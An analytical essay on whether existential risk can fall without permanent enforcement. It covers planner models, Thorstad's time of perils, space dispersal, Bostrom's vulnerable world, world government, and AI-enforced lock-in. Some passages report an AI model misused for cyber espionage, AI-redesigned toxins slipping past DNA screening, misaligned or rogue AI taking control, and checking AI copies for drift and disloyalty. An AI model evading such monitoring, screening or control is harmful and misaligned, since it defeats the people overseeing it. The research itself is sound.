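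Regulation can last without a permanent institution, because the planner's best choice at any moment depends on current technology and the value of the future, not on earlier policy. A series of temporary bodies could follow the same path if each one took over without a gap. In Jones's simplest model, each generation also decides for itself, and once people are rich enough, every generation has its own reason not to resume growth.

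A hazard can also fall in a way that needs less upkeep. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people must make new sacrifices for safety every year. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) instead treats safety as a stock of knowledge. Once an AI laboratory has learned how to halve the hazard, that knowledge also protects against later, more capable models. In one scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, which enough early safety research can cut to 8%. Such protection could outlast the body that funded it. But the scenario covers only a few years, knowledge about one model may not apply to the next, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

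### Objections to the planner

*The Economics of p(doom)* shows what happens when nobody tightens policy. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, who wrote it, consider an AI that runs the economy and pursues growth without accounting for its side effects. In one version the hazard is $\varepsilon \log C$, where $\varepsilon$ measures how dangerous consumption is. Extinction is certain, and if people start at subsistence and consumption grows at rate $g$, humanity lasts on average

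$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2\varepsilon g}}$$

years. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, that is 560 years at 5% growth and only 229 years at 30%. Extinction is certain even in a version where the hazard levels off below a fixed limit.

This result is consistent with the model with policy, because it describes the same situation without the safety response. Growiec and Prettner expect the hazard to rise and then fall if the AI's goals are corrigible, meaning that they adapt to new information and stay stable as the AI improves itself. A permanent human authority that fixed its rules before a new danger became apparent, and could not revise them, would also let the hazard rise.

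Aschenbrenner's original 2020 paper made risk depend on consumption, which people can reduce, and allowed that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk grew too quickly with the size of the economy. According to an online *Summary* of *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers this the best argument for the time of perils, but thinks that technology, not consumption, plausibly drives the most worrying risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their current model is robust to this criticism. The model does let technology raise the hazard directly, but it still assumes that giving up consumption can more than offset the effect of technology ($\beta > \alpha$). That assumption may hold for pollution or reactor safety, but it is much less clear for a weapon that a small group could build cheaply, and nobody has measured $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for existential risks.

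The assumption of a single planner is a bigger idealisation. Suppose ten identical countries each choose their own policy and count only their own citizens' losses. Each bears the full cost of its restraint but receives a tenth of the benefit, so the condition for its best policy becomes $C^{1-\gamma} = \beta\delta v/10$. At any given level of consumption and value of the future, the countries tolerate ten times the hazard. The hazard still rises and falls, but it peaks about a century from now instead of in 25 years, and the chance of survival in the simulation drops from 65% to roughly 10%. A treaty that made the countries act as one would be very valuable, even though they would eventually become safer without it.

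Competition can also push countries or companies forward when they would rather stop. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build AI with human-level general abilities. Above a critical market size, the firms race even though reaching the goal has negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but makes it more dangerous only on one side of that threshold. More wealth therefore does not reliably make such a race safer. The model also allows for remedies short of a world authority, including limits on resources and ways for firms to make binding commitments.

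People's response to danger may also weaken as the danger grows. In *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), a higher risk of extinction makes people less patient, because they are less likely to see the benefits of waiting. At a discount rate of 2%, a constant stream of benefits is worth 50 times its yearly value. If people also expect a 2% yearly chance of extinction, the stream is worth only 25 times its yearly value, so they will pay less to protect it. The effect is small at the simulation's hazard of 0.1% a year, but large at the hazards some people fear from AI.

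Evidence is mixed on whether societies buy more safety as they grow richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds that the data seem consistent with models in which they do. The United States spent about 4% of its national income on reducing the harm from the Covid-19 pandemic, according to *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, another paper by Jones. An earlier model he worked on implied that people would have paid 28% to avoid the pandemic.

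Spending aimed specifically at existential risk is tiny. In 2020, Ord estimated it at about $100 million a year, though Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this leaves out most of what counts as safety spending in their model, such as the cost of regulation. Low spending is consistent with their argument, because in their simulation it is best to spend nothing for another 25 years. But they cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that governments already do far less to reduce the risk than even an ordinary discount rate would justify. They also concede that if policy fails badly enough and for long enough, slowing technology could lower the total risk.

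## Can defences, dispersal or better judgement bring the hazard down?

A rich society can buy safety only if effective protection exists. Some protections, such as air filters that stop a virus, would work no matter who governed the world. Others, such as AI systems that police other AI systems, may need an authority much like the one in step 3 of the argument. If the first kind could lower the hazard far enough, nobody would need a permanent institution to do it.

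### The time of perils

The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In *Pale Blue Dot* he imagined life on many planets discovering science and quickly gaining the power to destroy itself. Some civilisations "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and survive, while others perish. Sagan thought the danger came from power growing faster than wisdom.

Thorstad turns this idea into a model in *High risk, low reward*. Humanity faces $N$ dangerous centuries with a risk $r$ in each, followed by a much lower risk $r_l$ in every later century. He then asks what it is worth to cut the risk in the present century alone by a fraction $f$. If each century of human life has value $v$, the answer is

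$$fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right] + fr(1-r)^{N-1}\,\frac{1-r_l}{r_l}\,v.$$

The first term is the gain during the dangerous period, which is at most one century's worth. The second is the added chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future. The table gives Thorstad's results, in centuries of human life, for a 10% cut when the risk is 20% a century. It also gives, in the second column, the chance of reaching safety without the cut, $(1-r)^N$.

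| Dangerous centuries | Chance of reaching safety | Value if later risk is 1% | Value if 0.1% | Value if 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 | 33% | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 | 1.2% | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 0.001% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

(Thorstad's prose gives 160 centuries for a later risk of 0.1%, but his table and formula give 16.)

He concludes that reducing risk now has enormous value only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. He compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should spend heavily on surviving until Monday, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time left.

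Thorstad doubts that both conditions hold. People who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and later technology will be more powerful still. So they need a reason to expect control over technology to improve faster than its destructive power. He examines three candidates (wisdom, economic growth and space settlement) and finds none strong enough. He sets aside a fourth, that AI might put civilisation under a single entity able to manage every risk.

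In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Rendall (2024) thinks the chance of a benign AI of that kind, or of successful space settlement, is high enough to change the result. He puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. When a reader asked why not 0.5%, he replied that the figure was just his subjective judgement.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of the best case in the table, in which two dangerous centuries are followed by a risk of 0.01% a century, and that otherwise the risk stays at 20% a century for ever. Thorstad's 10% cut in risk is then worth about 16 centuries, and the chance of surviving 1,000 centuries is about 6% instead of practically zero. If the chance of the best case is only 0.5%, the cut is worth less than one century. Thorstad's doubts about each route to safety are enough to make the best case unlikely, but he would have to rule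 it out almost completely to make it negligible.

### Which defences need an enforcer?

In a 2022 comment reproduced in the EA Forum's *Time of perils*, Carl Shulman gives seven reasons to expect the hazard to approach zero within a few centuries. Most of them clearly do not need an enforcer, though he does not sort them that way.

| Development | Danger it reduces | Who has to keep it going |
|---|---|---|
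| Wealth and better technology | Natural disasters | Any country that can afford it |
| Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation | Pathogens | People who want to avoid infection |
| Technology for enduring a nuclear winter | Wars between other countries | Each neutral country |
| Cheap local production | Broken supply chains | Each region |
| Settlement of space | Local disasters | Each settlement |
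| Aligned AI | Misaligned AI | Whoever runs the aligned AI, with a lasting lead over rivals |
| Stable policies, such as treaties that AI systems enforce | War with weapons of mass destruction | A joint enforcement system |

The first five defences can last without a central authority because the people who pay for them also benefit. A hospital with good air filters is safer even if the hospital next door has none. A neutral country that can grow food without sunlight does not need the power to stop other countries fighting. These defences also weaken one of Thorstad's objections to growth, that countries will underspend on safety because most of the benefit goes to foreigners.

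His other objection is that protective technology can itself be dangerous. Extra workers cannot stop a large asteroid with today's technology, so someone would have to develop a way to deflect it. Thorstad reports that Ord considers this a bad idea, because miners or armed forces could use the same technology to send an asteroid towards the Earth. The objection is much weaker for defences against disease, since an air filter or a protective suit has little use as a weapon.

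The larger problem is that the first five developments do little about AI. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk from unaligned AI at about one in ten this century, out of a total existential risk of one in six. If people eliminated every other risk but this one stayed at one in ten per century, they would have a 35% chance of surviving ten centuries. Most of the remaining danger would depend on the development in the sixth row of the table.

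A reader of Shulman's comment doubted that aligned AI could reliably stop misaligned AI, and thought the risk from this alone could be 1% to 5% a century. Even a 1% risk would make a long future very unlikely, as the first column of values in Thorstad's table shows. Shulman replied that a rogue AI today could multiply very rapidly because the solar system has vast unused energy and material. Once aligned AIs are using those resources, he expects a new rogue to be hopelessly outnumbered, with perhaps trillions of aligned AIs for every human being.

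Another objection is that numbers may not help. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Jordan Stone argues that destruction is ultimately easier than defence. Countries take centuries to build, but nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. An AI that did not care about its own survival would have even more ways to attack. Shulman's reasoning applies to a rogue that must gather resources before it can do much harm, but not to one that can cause a catastrophe with what it already has.

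Many states could each police their own territory with AI, so the sixth development does not strictly require a world government. But somebody would have to police everywhere indefinitely, or a rogue could grow wherever or whenever policing was absent. This is permanence in the weakest of the three senses, a function that someone must always perform.

### Attack and defence since 2025

In computer security, AI has helped both defenders and attackers. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest between AI systems that find and repair flaws in software. Together the systems found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 a task. That November, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model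 Claude against about thirty organisations. AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and a few of the attacks succeeded, although Claude's output sometimes listed login details that did not work.

Neither case settles which side benefits more. DARPA's contestants could read the source code, which outside attackers often cannot, and the hackers used a model whose developer could watch them. But the contest does show a difficulty for defenders, because an attacker may need only one flaw and the contestants left 11 of the 54 known flaws unrepaired.

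AI has weakened one barrier to biological attack, the shortage of expertise. Götting and colleagues (2025), in *Virology Capabilities Test*, tested AI models and virologists on practical laboratory questions that are hard to answer by searching the internet. OpenAI's o3 model got 44% right, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions chosen to suit their specialities. Answering questions is easier than growing a virus, but the need for tacit laboratory knowledge had been one reason to think few people could make a biological weapon.

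As a defence, companies that make DNA to order screen customers' requests for anything dangerous. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign toxins and other harmful proteins, and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. After developers improved the software, it caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The designs existed only on computers, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

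A 97% success rate gives good protection against a single order but much less against a long series. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of getting through, 23 attempts would give an even chance that at least one did. Such a filter lowers the hazard by a fixed percentage, which only delays catastrophe unless people keep improving the filter or the number of attempts falls. People can also overlook a gap in a filter for months, as Anthropic did with its classifiers.

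Shulman's physical barriers, such as air filters and ultraviolet lamps, have an advantage over screening software because they work on viruses that nobody has seen before. The software has to recognise a dangerous sequence, and an AI can search for one that the software will miss.

### The arithmetic of dispersal

Sagan thought that every civilisation would have to settle other worlds to survive. Settlements work like the backup copies that Sandberg and Armstrong consider. If each of $n$ settlements has an independent chance $p$ of perishing in any century, and survivors rebuild the lost ones before the next, the chance of losing all of them in a given century is $p^n$, which falls as settlements are added.

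If $p$ is 20%, two settlements reduce the joint hazard to 4% a century and five reduce it to 0.03%. Nine reduce it to about one in two million, which gives a 99.5% chance of surviving a million years.

To last for ever, humanity would have to keep adding settlements. Let the number in century $t$ be

$$n(t) = c\,\frac{\ln t}{\ln(1/p)}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad p^{n(t)} = e^{-n(t)\ln(1/p)} = t^{-c}.$$

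The hazard now falls as a power of time, so its sum is finite only if $c$ is greater than 1. At $p = 20\%$, the threshold corresponds to one extra settlement each time humanity's total age in space grows fivefold, or between four and five settlements by the thousandth century and between eight and nine by the millionth. (Settlements come in whole numbers, but Sandberg and Armstrong show that rounding does not affect the result.)

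Nine settlements would lose nearly two per century on average, so people would spend most of their effort replacing lost settlements rather than expanding. Slow rebuilding would weaken the protection. In *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, Sandberg notes that a population still recovering from one disaster is vulnerable to a smaller one, which raises the average hazard.

Dispersal also cannot protect anyone for ever, because the accelerating expansion of the universe will eventually carry distant galaxies out of reach, and without new material the number of copies must stop growing. This limit hardly matters over a million years.

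### Threats that settlements share

Dispersal protects best when settlements fail independently. Sandberg and Armstrong consider a population of $M$ copies, each with a chance $p$ of being lost, in which a fraction $s$ always share the same fate. The chance of losing everything is then $p^{1+(1-s)M}$. For example, if eight out of ten settlements depend on the same supplies from Earth, the ten are only as safe as three independent ones. With $p = 0.2$, the joint hazard is 0.8% instead of one in ten million. This kind of dependence is manageable because adding more independent settlements still drives the hazard towards zero.

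A threat that reaches every settlement is much worse. In the next table, $p$ is again 20%, with one of two kinds of shared threat added. The first comes from outside and has a 1% chance of destroying everyone in any century, however many settlements there are. The second comes from the settlements themselves, each of which has a 0.01% chance per century of starting a disaster that destroys them all.

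| Settlements | Independent failures only | With a 1% outside threat | With a 0.01% threat from each settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20.8% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 1.0% | 0.07% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | negligible | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | negligible | 1.0% | 63% |

Dispersal stops helping with the outside threat once the hazard falls to 1%, while with the internal threat the hazard falls until there are six settlements and then rises. *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* (2026), Stone's follow-up, argues for an optimal number of settlements and quotes Ord on the reason: if no defence were possible, a civilisation with 100 billion settled star systems would run 100 billion centuries' worth of this risk every century.

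Stone's candidates for such a threat include self-replicating weapons and vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the basic state of space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. He is unsure whether any are possible. He puts the probability that at least some are real and could destroy a galactic civilisation at between 20% and 70%, "depending on the day".

Hostile AI is the more immediate concern. Thorstad finds it hard to imagine that a superintelligence controlling the whole Earth would fail to overcome a few colonists on Mars. He accepts that settling space would help greatly against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but natural risks are a tiny part of Ord's total risk estimate.

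*Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), an earlier post by Rendall, replies that some settlers would leave to get away from everyone else. They could cut off communication so that a hostile AI or a dangerous ideology could not be transmitted to them. Only a minority would need to survive for humanity to have a long future. A critic answered that a capable AI could send a weapon instead. A present-day spacecraft takes only about ten years to reach Pluto, and colonies there would be far more fragile than cities on Earth. Rendall thinks the attacker would need a strange motive, but the critic points out that an AI that wanted every available resource would have one.

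War between settlements could also link their fates. The political scientist Daniel Deudney compares a settled solar system to "the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs". Rendall expects distance to make such wars difficult and pointless, and notes that countries that have few dealings with each other, such as Bolivia and Bhutan, have little to fight about. Ćirković, replying to the philosopher Phil Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, also rejects the prediction of constant conflict and warns that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent a flourishing future in space.

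Distance gives better protection between stars, because an attack would take years to arrive. But Thorstad points out that it will take millennia for people to spread across many star systems. If it takes twenty centuries and the risk is 20% in each, humanity has a 1.2% chance of surviving that long. Dispersal is therefore unlikely to end the time of perils, though it could keep a civilisation safe afterwards.

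It might not remove the need for an enforcer either. Stone thinks effective governance would have to be in place before the first interstellar mission, and says some of its requirements basically describe God. His 2026 post considers a looser arrangement in which neighbours jointly restrain any civilisation that gathers enough energy to threaten everyone. He expects this to fail often if there are billions of civilisations with different values. He is less worried if advanced civilisations tend to reach the same moral conclusions, because they would only have to agree not to risk destroying everything.

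### Better judgement

Sagan and Ord both hope that humanity will become wise enough to handle its power. Ord compares humanity to a young person who still has to acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. These would be virtues of civilisation as a whole, so institutions could become more patient even if the average person did not. Bostrom suggested in 2014 that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century.

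Thorstad objects that nobody has explained how such changes would lower the risk by enough, which in his model means from 20% to 0.01% a century, a factor of 2,000. He considers whether two of Ord's virtues, unity and patience, could achieve this. Unity would make governments count the losses of all humanity, not just their own citizens. But a country with 5% of the world's population already counts a twentieth of those losses, so unity would make existential risk at most twenty times as important to it. For India and China, which each have over 15%, the factor would be below seven. Patience could come from citizens' assemblies or commissioners who speak for future generations, but Thorstad expects voters to reject a government much more patient than they are.

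He allows that several virtues together might be enough. If unity cut the risk by a factor of twenty, and patience and better forecasting each cut it by a further factor of ten, the risk would fall by a factor of 2,000. That estimate is generous, because treating a risk as twenty times as important does not make it twenty times smaller, and the three changes might all prevent the same disasters. Engineering is a more hopeful comparison, since people have made aircraft and computers thousands of times more reliable. But engineers learned much of what they know from failures, and people cannot learn from existential catastrophes in this way.

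How much better judgement can achieve also depends on who can cause the disaster. A nuclear war requires a decision by one of a few governments, so wiser leaders and better procedures could greatly reduce the risk. If anyone could build a weapon capable of destroying civilisation, preventing the disaster would require good judgement from everybody. Even if better judgement cut Bostrom's figure of over 8,000 people willing to destroy civilisation by a factor of a thousand, about eight would remain.

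## Why hold that only permanent enforcement will do?

Even eight such people would be too many if any one of them could destroy civilisation. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to do it would cut the risk from an easily made weapon by only 5% to 10%. Nobody knows in advance whether devastating the world with a new weapon will take one attacker or thousands, and in most of those cases halving the number of willing people would not change the outcome. If there is also no defence against the weapon and nobody can un-invent it, people have to stop every attempt for as long as anyone could make one.

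The strongest case for permanent enforcement applies to a world that is "permanently vulnerable" in Bostrom's sense. How convincing it is depends on how dangerous the technology would be without enforcement. Bostrom imagines a biological weapon that five semi-skilled people could make in a year and that would kill billions after a single release. He thinks it would probably destroy civilisation within a few years under present conditions. Suppose that means a hazard of 30% a year without enforcement. An authority that stopped every attempt for 99 years of each century, but lapsed for the other year, would leave only a 3% chance of avoiding the disaster for a thousand years. If the hazard without enforcement were 1% a year, the same enforcement would leave a 90% chance.

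### Four vulnerabilities and two remedies

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities into four types, which need different remedies.

| Type | What makes the world vulnerable | Bostrom's example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing, and global governance if any state refuses to police |
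| 2a | Powerful states gain strong reasons to use a destructive weapon | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation | Global governance |
| 2b | Many people each gain by doing slight damage that adds up to devastation | Global warming several times as severe as expected | Global governance, with more policing if the damage is hard to observe |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden flaw that causes devastation by accident | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Greater caution |

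*Preventive policing* means that a state can intercept almost anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. Bostrom illustrates it with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyzes the recordings and alerts a human officer to anything suspicious. If the system cost $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of world output. He gave the device an Orwellian name, the "freedom tag", to remind readers that a government could also use it for other purposes.

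The policing would have to be extraordinarily reliable. If 8,000 people tried to cause mass destruction and the police stopped 99% of them, 80 would succeed. Civilisation might survive that if each attacker destroyed one city. But if a single success could kill billions, the police would need to stop all 8,000, and to have a 99% chance of doing so, they could miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000.

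It would also have to cover every country. If a state with 1% of the world's population refused to take part, about 80 of the 8,000 would go unwatched. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, even if its reason for refusing is to protect its citizens' privacy. He therefore wants *global governance* strong enough to make every state comply.

Policing does little to prevent wars between states, and Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars depended on governments with great power over their own people. A system of global governance could ban the weapon's use and send inspectors, or keep its own arsenal to deter anyone from rearming.

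Neither remedy reliably prevents a Type 0 disaster. By definition, the people in charge would have gone ahead even if the whole world had coordinated perfectly, because they misjudged the danger. A permanent world authority could make the same mistake.

### Why the capacity must come first

Bostrom doubts that we could wait for a dangerous invention to appear and still have time to build whatever is needed. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill millions. A surveillance system would take years to build, but there might be only hours or days of warning.

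International agreements can take even longer. During the Cold War, both superpowers knew that nuclear war could destroy them, and getting rid of the weapons would have saved more than ten trillion dollars. After decades of effort they had achieved only limited disarmament.

If a dangerous invention could appear at any time, the capacity to control it must exist permanently, even when no such invention is known. But Bostrom suggests that governments could build a surveillance system in advance and leave most of it switched off. He admits that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on for its own purposes. One safeguard would be to require several independent parties to consent before the system could operate.

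Bostrom reaches no overall verdict on the two remedies. He discusses their drawbacks only briefly, but says this does not mean he thinks they are weak objections. His argument supports giving a world authority only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns and to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation, not control over taxes, schools or trade. It also does not require the authority to be legitimate. One superpower that could impose its will in an emergency would be enough to address the vulnerability.

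In practice he would start with narrower measures, such as vetting laboratory staff and letting only a few closely monitored companies make DNA. He warns that these would cover only some dangers and might protect people only temporarily.

### The nuclear one-worlders

People made a similar argument about nuclear weapons in the 1940s. According to Inkstick's *Manhattan Project scientists believed the way we get out alive*, scientists on the American bomb project were already calling for world control of nuclear energy before the first test. Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, writes that "nuclear one-worldism" dominated the debate until about 1960. Its supporters believed nuclear weapons had made a world of separate sovereign states too dangerous, and many expected a nuclear war soon unless this changed. Some wanted a world state, while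 others feared it would become a despotism nobody could check.

A few supporters of world government were willing to use force. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) reports that the philosopher Bertrand Russell once argued for war against the Soviet Union as the only way to create one in time.

Campbell Craig, a historian of the Cold War, gives the clearest argument that the solution has to be permanent. In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, he considers the hope that people will come to find nuclear weapons as abhorrent as slavery. He replies that people could later change their minds, and the weapons could still be built. He concludes that only a world state with a monopoly on nuclear weapons could solve the problem reliably and for good. His reply also applies in part to his own solution, because the officials of a world state could change their minds too, although a monopoly would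 make rearmament much harder.

The United States came closest to proposing such a system in 1946. A State Department report recommended international inspection and the gradual transfer of American nuclear materials and knowledge to the United Nations. President Truman's advisers backed away from the plan after learning of Soviet spying. The version that the financier Bernard Baruch presented that June let the United States keep everything until inspections were fully in place, and removed the veto over punishing violators. Stalin would not accept inspectors whom he expected the Americans to control. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff thought even a 99% guarantee against Soviet cheating would not be enough.

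The Federation of American Scientists (2007) judged in retrospect that world government "is not necessary to address nuclear dangers". Eighty years without nuclear war is evidence against the view that war was imminent, but only weak evidence against a hazard of around 1% a year. In *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) still describes the threat of nuclear war as an emergency that the existing international order has failed to address.

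### Restraint without a world state

Deudney agrees that states acting alone can no longer protect their people from nuclear weapons, but he rejects a world state. As Craig explains Deudney's view, a government that nobody could resist might kill its own citizens, which would defeat the purpose of creating it. Deudney also points out that a world government would have no foreign enemies, so it would not need the kind of army that makes ordinary states dangerous.

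He proposes that states restrain one another instead. They would stand down most of their nuclear forces and slow the launch of the rest, and several separate authorities would have to agree before anyone could use them. Every state would depend on this system for its security, but no one would rule it.

Craig doubts this could work. Nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, so a body that reliably prevented cheating would need many of the powers of a state. He thinks only the United States could set up the liberal order Deudney favours, and expects Russia and China to refuse to join for the same reason Stalin did. Craig's world state faces the same obstacle, since he accepts that other countries would reject one that the United States dominated.

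By Deudney's own account, mutual restraint requires a lot of upkeep. New technology keeps making arms agreements obsolete, and several major treaties have collapsed since about 2000. He blames governments for failing to maintain them. His system would therefore need many governments to keep working at it permanently, but it would not need a permanent ruler.

### Would world governance end the time of perils?

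The one-worlders argued that people should create a world authority. In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, Jebari and Adler (2025) argue that one will probably emerge anyway and greatly reduce the risk of extinction. They use "world system of governance" for anything from a close union of states to a world state, provided it makes war much less likely, has accepted authority to settle disputes and helps countries cooperate.

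They draw on three schools of international relations:

- Some realists, who think states mainly seek security, expect nuclear weapons to push states into accepting a common power.
- Alexander Wendt, a constructivist, thinks that people and states struggle for recognition as equals, and that only a world state can guarantee it. He guesses that one will form within about 200 years.
- Liberals expect trade, democracy and international institutions to bind countries together until war is practically impossible. World trade grew from about 25% of world output in 1972 to 63% in 2022.

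The political scientist John Mearsheimer, another realist, disagrees with these predictions. He thinks that states will never give up their sovereignty peacefully and that oceans prevent any one of them from conquering the world. Jebari and Adler reply that oceans matter less as military technology improves, but they rely largely on the liberals to answer his point about sovereignty. Their evidence about timing is mostly extrapolated from fifty years of growth in trade and institutions, a period in which the treaties Deudney describes also collapsed.

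Jebari and Adler think world governance would lower the risk by preventing wars between great powers, ending arms races and making it easier to deal with shared dangers such as pandemics. They cite a Soviet programme able to make up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox as an example of what rivalry can produce. Thorstad argues that unity would make governments value survival at most twenty times as much. Jebari and Adler reply that most of the benefit would come from removing the reasons for war and competition, not from making leaders care more about survival.

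They concede that the size of the reduction is "difficult to predict" and that the remaining risk might not be zero. The next table starts from Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk per century, which they also use, and shows the effect of reductions of different sizes.

| Cut in hazard | Hazard per century | Survival, 1,000 years | Survival, 10,000 years | Survival, 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
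| None | 17% | 16% | 1 in 83 million | practically 0 |
| 50% | 8.3% | 42% | 0.02% | practically 0 |
| 90% | 1.7% | 85% | 19% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 0.17% | 98% | 85% | 1 in 18 million |
| 99.99% | 0.0017% | 99.98% | 99.8% | 85% |

Jebari and Adler conclude that the coming centuries, and perhaps millennia, are likely to be survivable. A 90% cut in the hazard rate would be enough for a thousand years, and a 99% cut for ten thousand. But the time of perils hypothesis requires the rate to fall much further and stay there permanently, and only the 99.99% cut in the table comes close to a fall that large. Their mechanisms give good reasons to expect the hazard to fall, but not to expect it to fall that far.

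The largest gap is that peace between states would not stop individuals or small groups from making Bostrom's biological weapon. Jebari and Adler say that terrorist attacks are unlikely to threaten extinction, which may be true of attacks with today's weapons but would not be true of attacks with that one. To prevent them, a world system would also need something like Bostrom's preventive policing.

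The reduction must also last. Jebari and Adler point out that Wendt, Deudney and others expect their preferred systems to be stable, but give no estimate of how long one would survive. They describe world governance as giving humanity time to find other ways to reduce risk, a more modest role than holding the hazard near zero forever. Humanity would also have to survive until the system formed. At a risk of one in six per century, the chance of surviving the 200 years Wendt allows for this is 69%.

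### Could AI make an institution last?

If a human institution tried to enforce a rule for a million years, its founders would die, their successors would want different things, and rivals might eventually overthrow it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that AI could remove all three problems. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They think an institution run by such systems could pursue almost any goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. One of their examples is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

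The first requirement is to preserve the goal. A written law is brief, and later readers disagree about what its authors meant. The founders could instead store an AI that had discussed the law with them at length and could judge cases they had never considered. Comparing digital copies of the AI would also correct errors. If each copy has a one in a thousand chance of getting a particular digit wrong, a majority of three copies is wrong about three times in a million, and a majority of five about once in a hundred million. Keeping copies in many places would ensure that no local disaster destroyed them all.

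Even with perfect storage, an institution could *drift*, meaning that what it tries to do gradually changes. AI systems that act in the world have to learn, and learning might change their goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions. The institution could frequently reset its AI systems to an earlier, well-tested state. For important decisions, it could start fresh copies of the original AI, explain the situation to each in a different way and compare their answers. It could also test systems in simulated crises and examine their internal workings for signs of disloyalty. As a last resort, it could avoid any ideas that seemed to change its systems' goals, or even halt technological progress.

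Finally, the institution would have to prevent *disruption* from outside. It could survive years without sunlight after an asteroid impact by using nuclear power or stored energy. It would defend itself against people and hostile AI with loyal AI systems that far outnumbered any possible opponents. It would also need to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival of similar strength or escaping into space to build one there.

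Watching everybody would at first be expensive. *AGI and Lock-in* puts the 2022 price of renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain at about $10 an hour. Constant use would cost about $88,000 a year for each person watched. The price would have to fall about 600-fold to reach Bostrom's $140. At the rates the paper cites for past decades, that would take 11 to 36 years. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

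### What the argument assumes

The argument depends most heavily on alignment. Finnveden and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to give an advanced AI the goals its developers intend. They expect a solution to be possible with enough time and effort, partly because the institution would need only human-level AI and could ban more capable systems that it did not trust. A weapons ban might still work if the AI made small errors in interpreting it, as long as the AI stopped every serious violation. Finnveden and colleagues expect misaligned systems to take control if people build powerful AI without solving alignment, so humanity would lose the chance to set up any such institution.

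They are most confident about storing goals and preventing disruption, and less confident about alignment and drift. They know of no decisive objection to complete stability, but admit that they cannot identify and rule out every source of drift.

Majority votes help only if the copies fail independently, and copies from the same training process could share a hidden flaw. If such a flaw had even a one in a thousand chance of breaking the institution each century, the institution would almost certainly not last a million years.

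Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up growth and new technology. But Bostrom counts such permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in itself.

The argument about disruption assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Finnveden and colleagues say little about how it would gain that dominance, except that most of the world's powers might agree to create it. AI might help them agree, because they could design a system to enforce a compromise and then give it the means to do so.

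### Constitutions and treaties that AI enforces

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill turns these ideas into a plan for enforcing a constitution. A dominant government would first align an AGI with the constitution and then give the AGI the power to enforce it, for instance by making all military and police AI obey the AGI. The government would store copies of the AGI in several places and regularly restart the original to check that working versions had not drifted. MacAskill compares this to asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant by the US Constitution, instead of leaving its interpretation to the Supreme Court.

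The government could build up to permanent power in stages. It might entrench itself for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, and use those to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it leads to permanence depends on the risk at each stage. If every stage carried a 10% chance of losing power, the government would have a 35% chance of completing ten stages, or about 10,000 years, but would still be certain to fall eventually. If the risk instead started at 10% and halved at each stage, it would have an 81% chance of never falling.

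MacAskill also considers treaties between countries when none is dominant. Each country would let the others verify that all its military and police AI was loyal to the treaty. The treaty might be permanent or temporary. This arrangement resembles Deudney's mutual restraint, with AI enforcing it.

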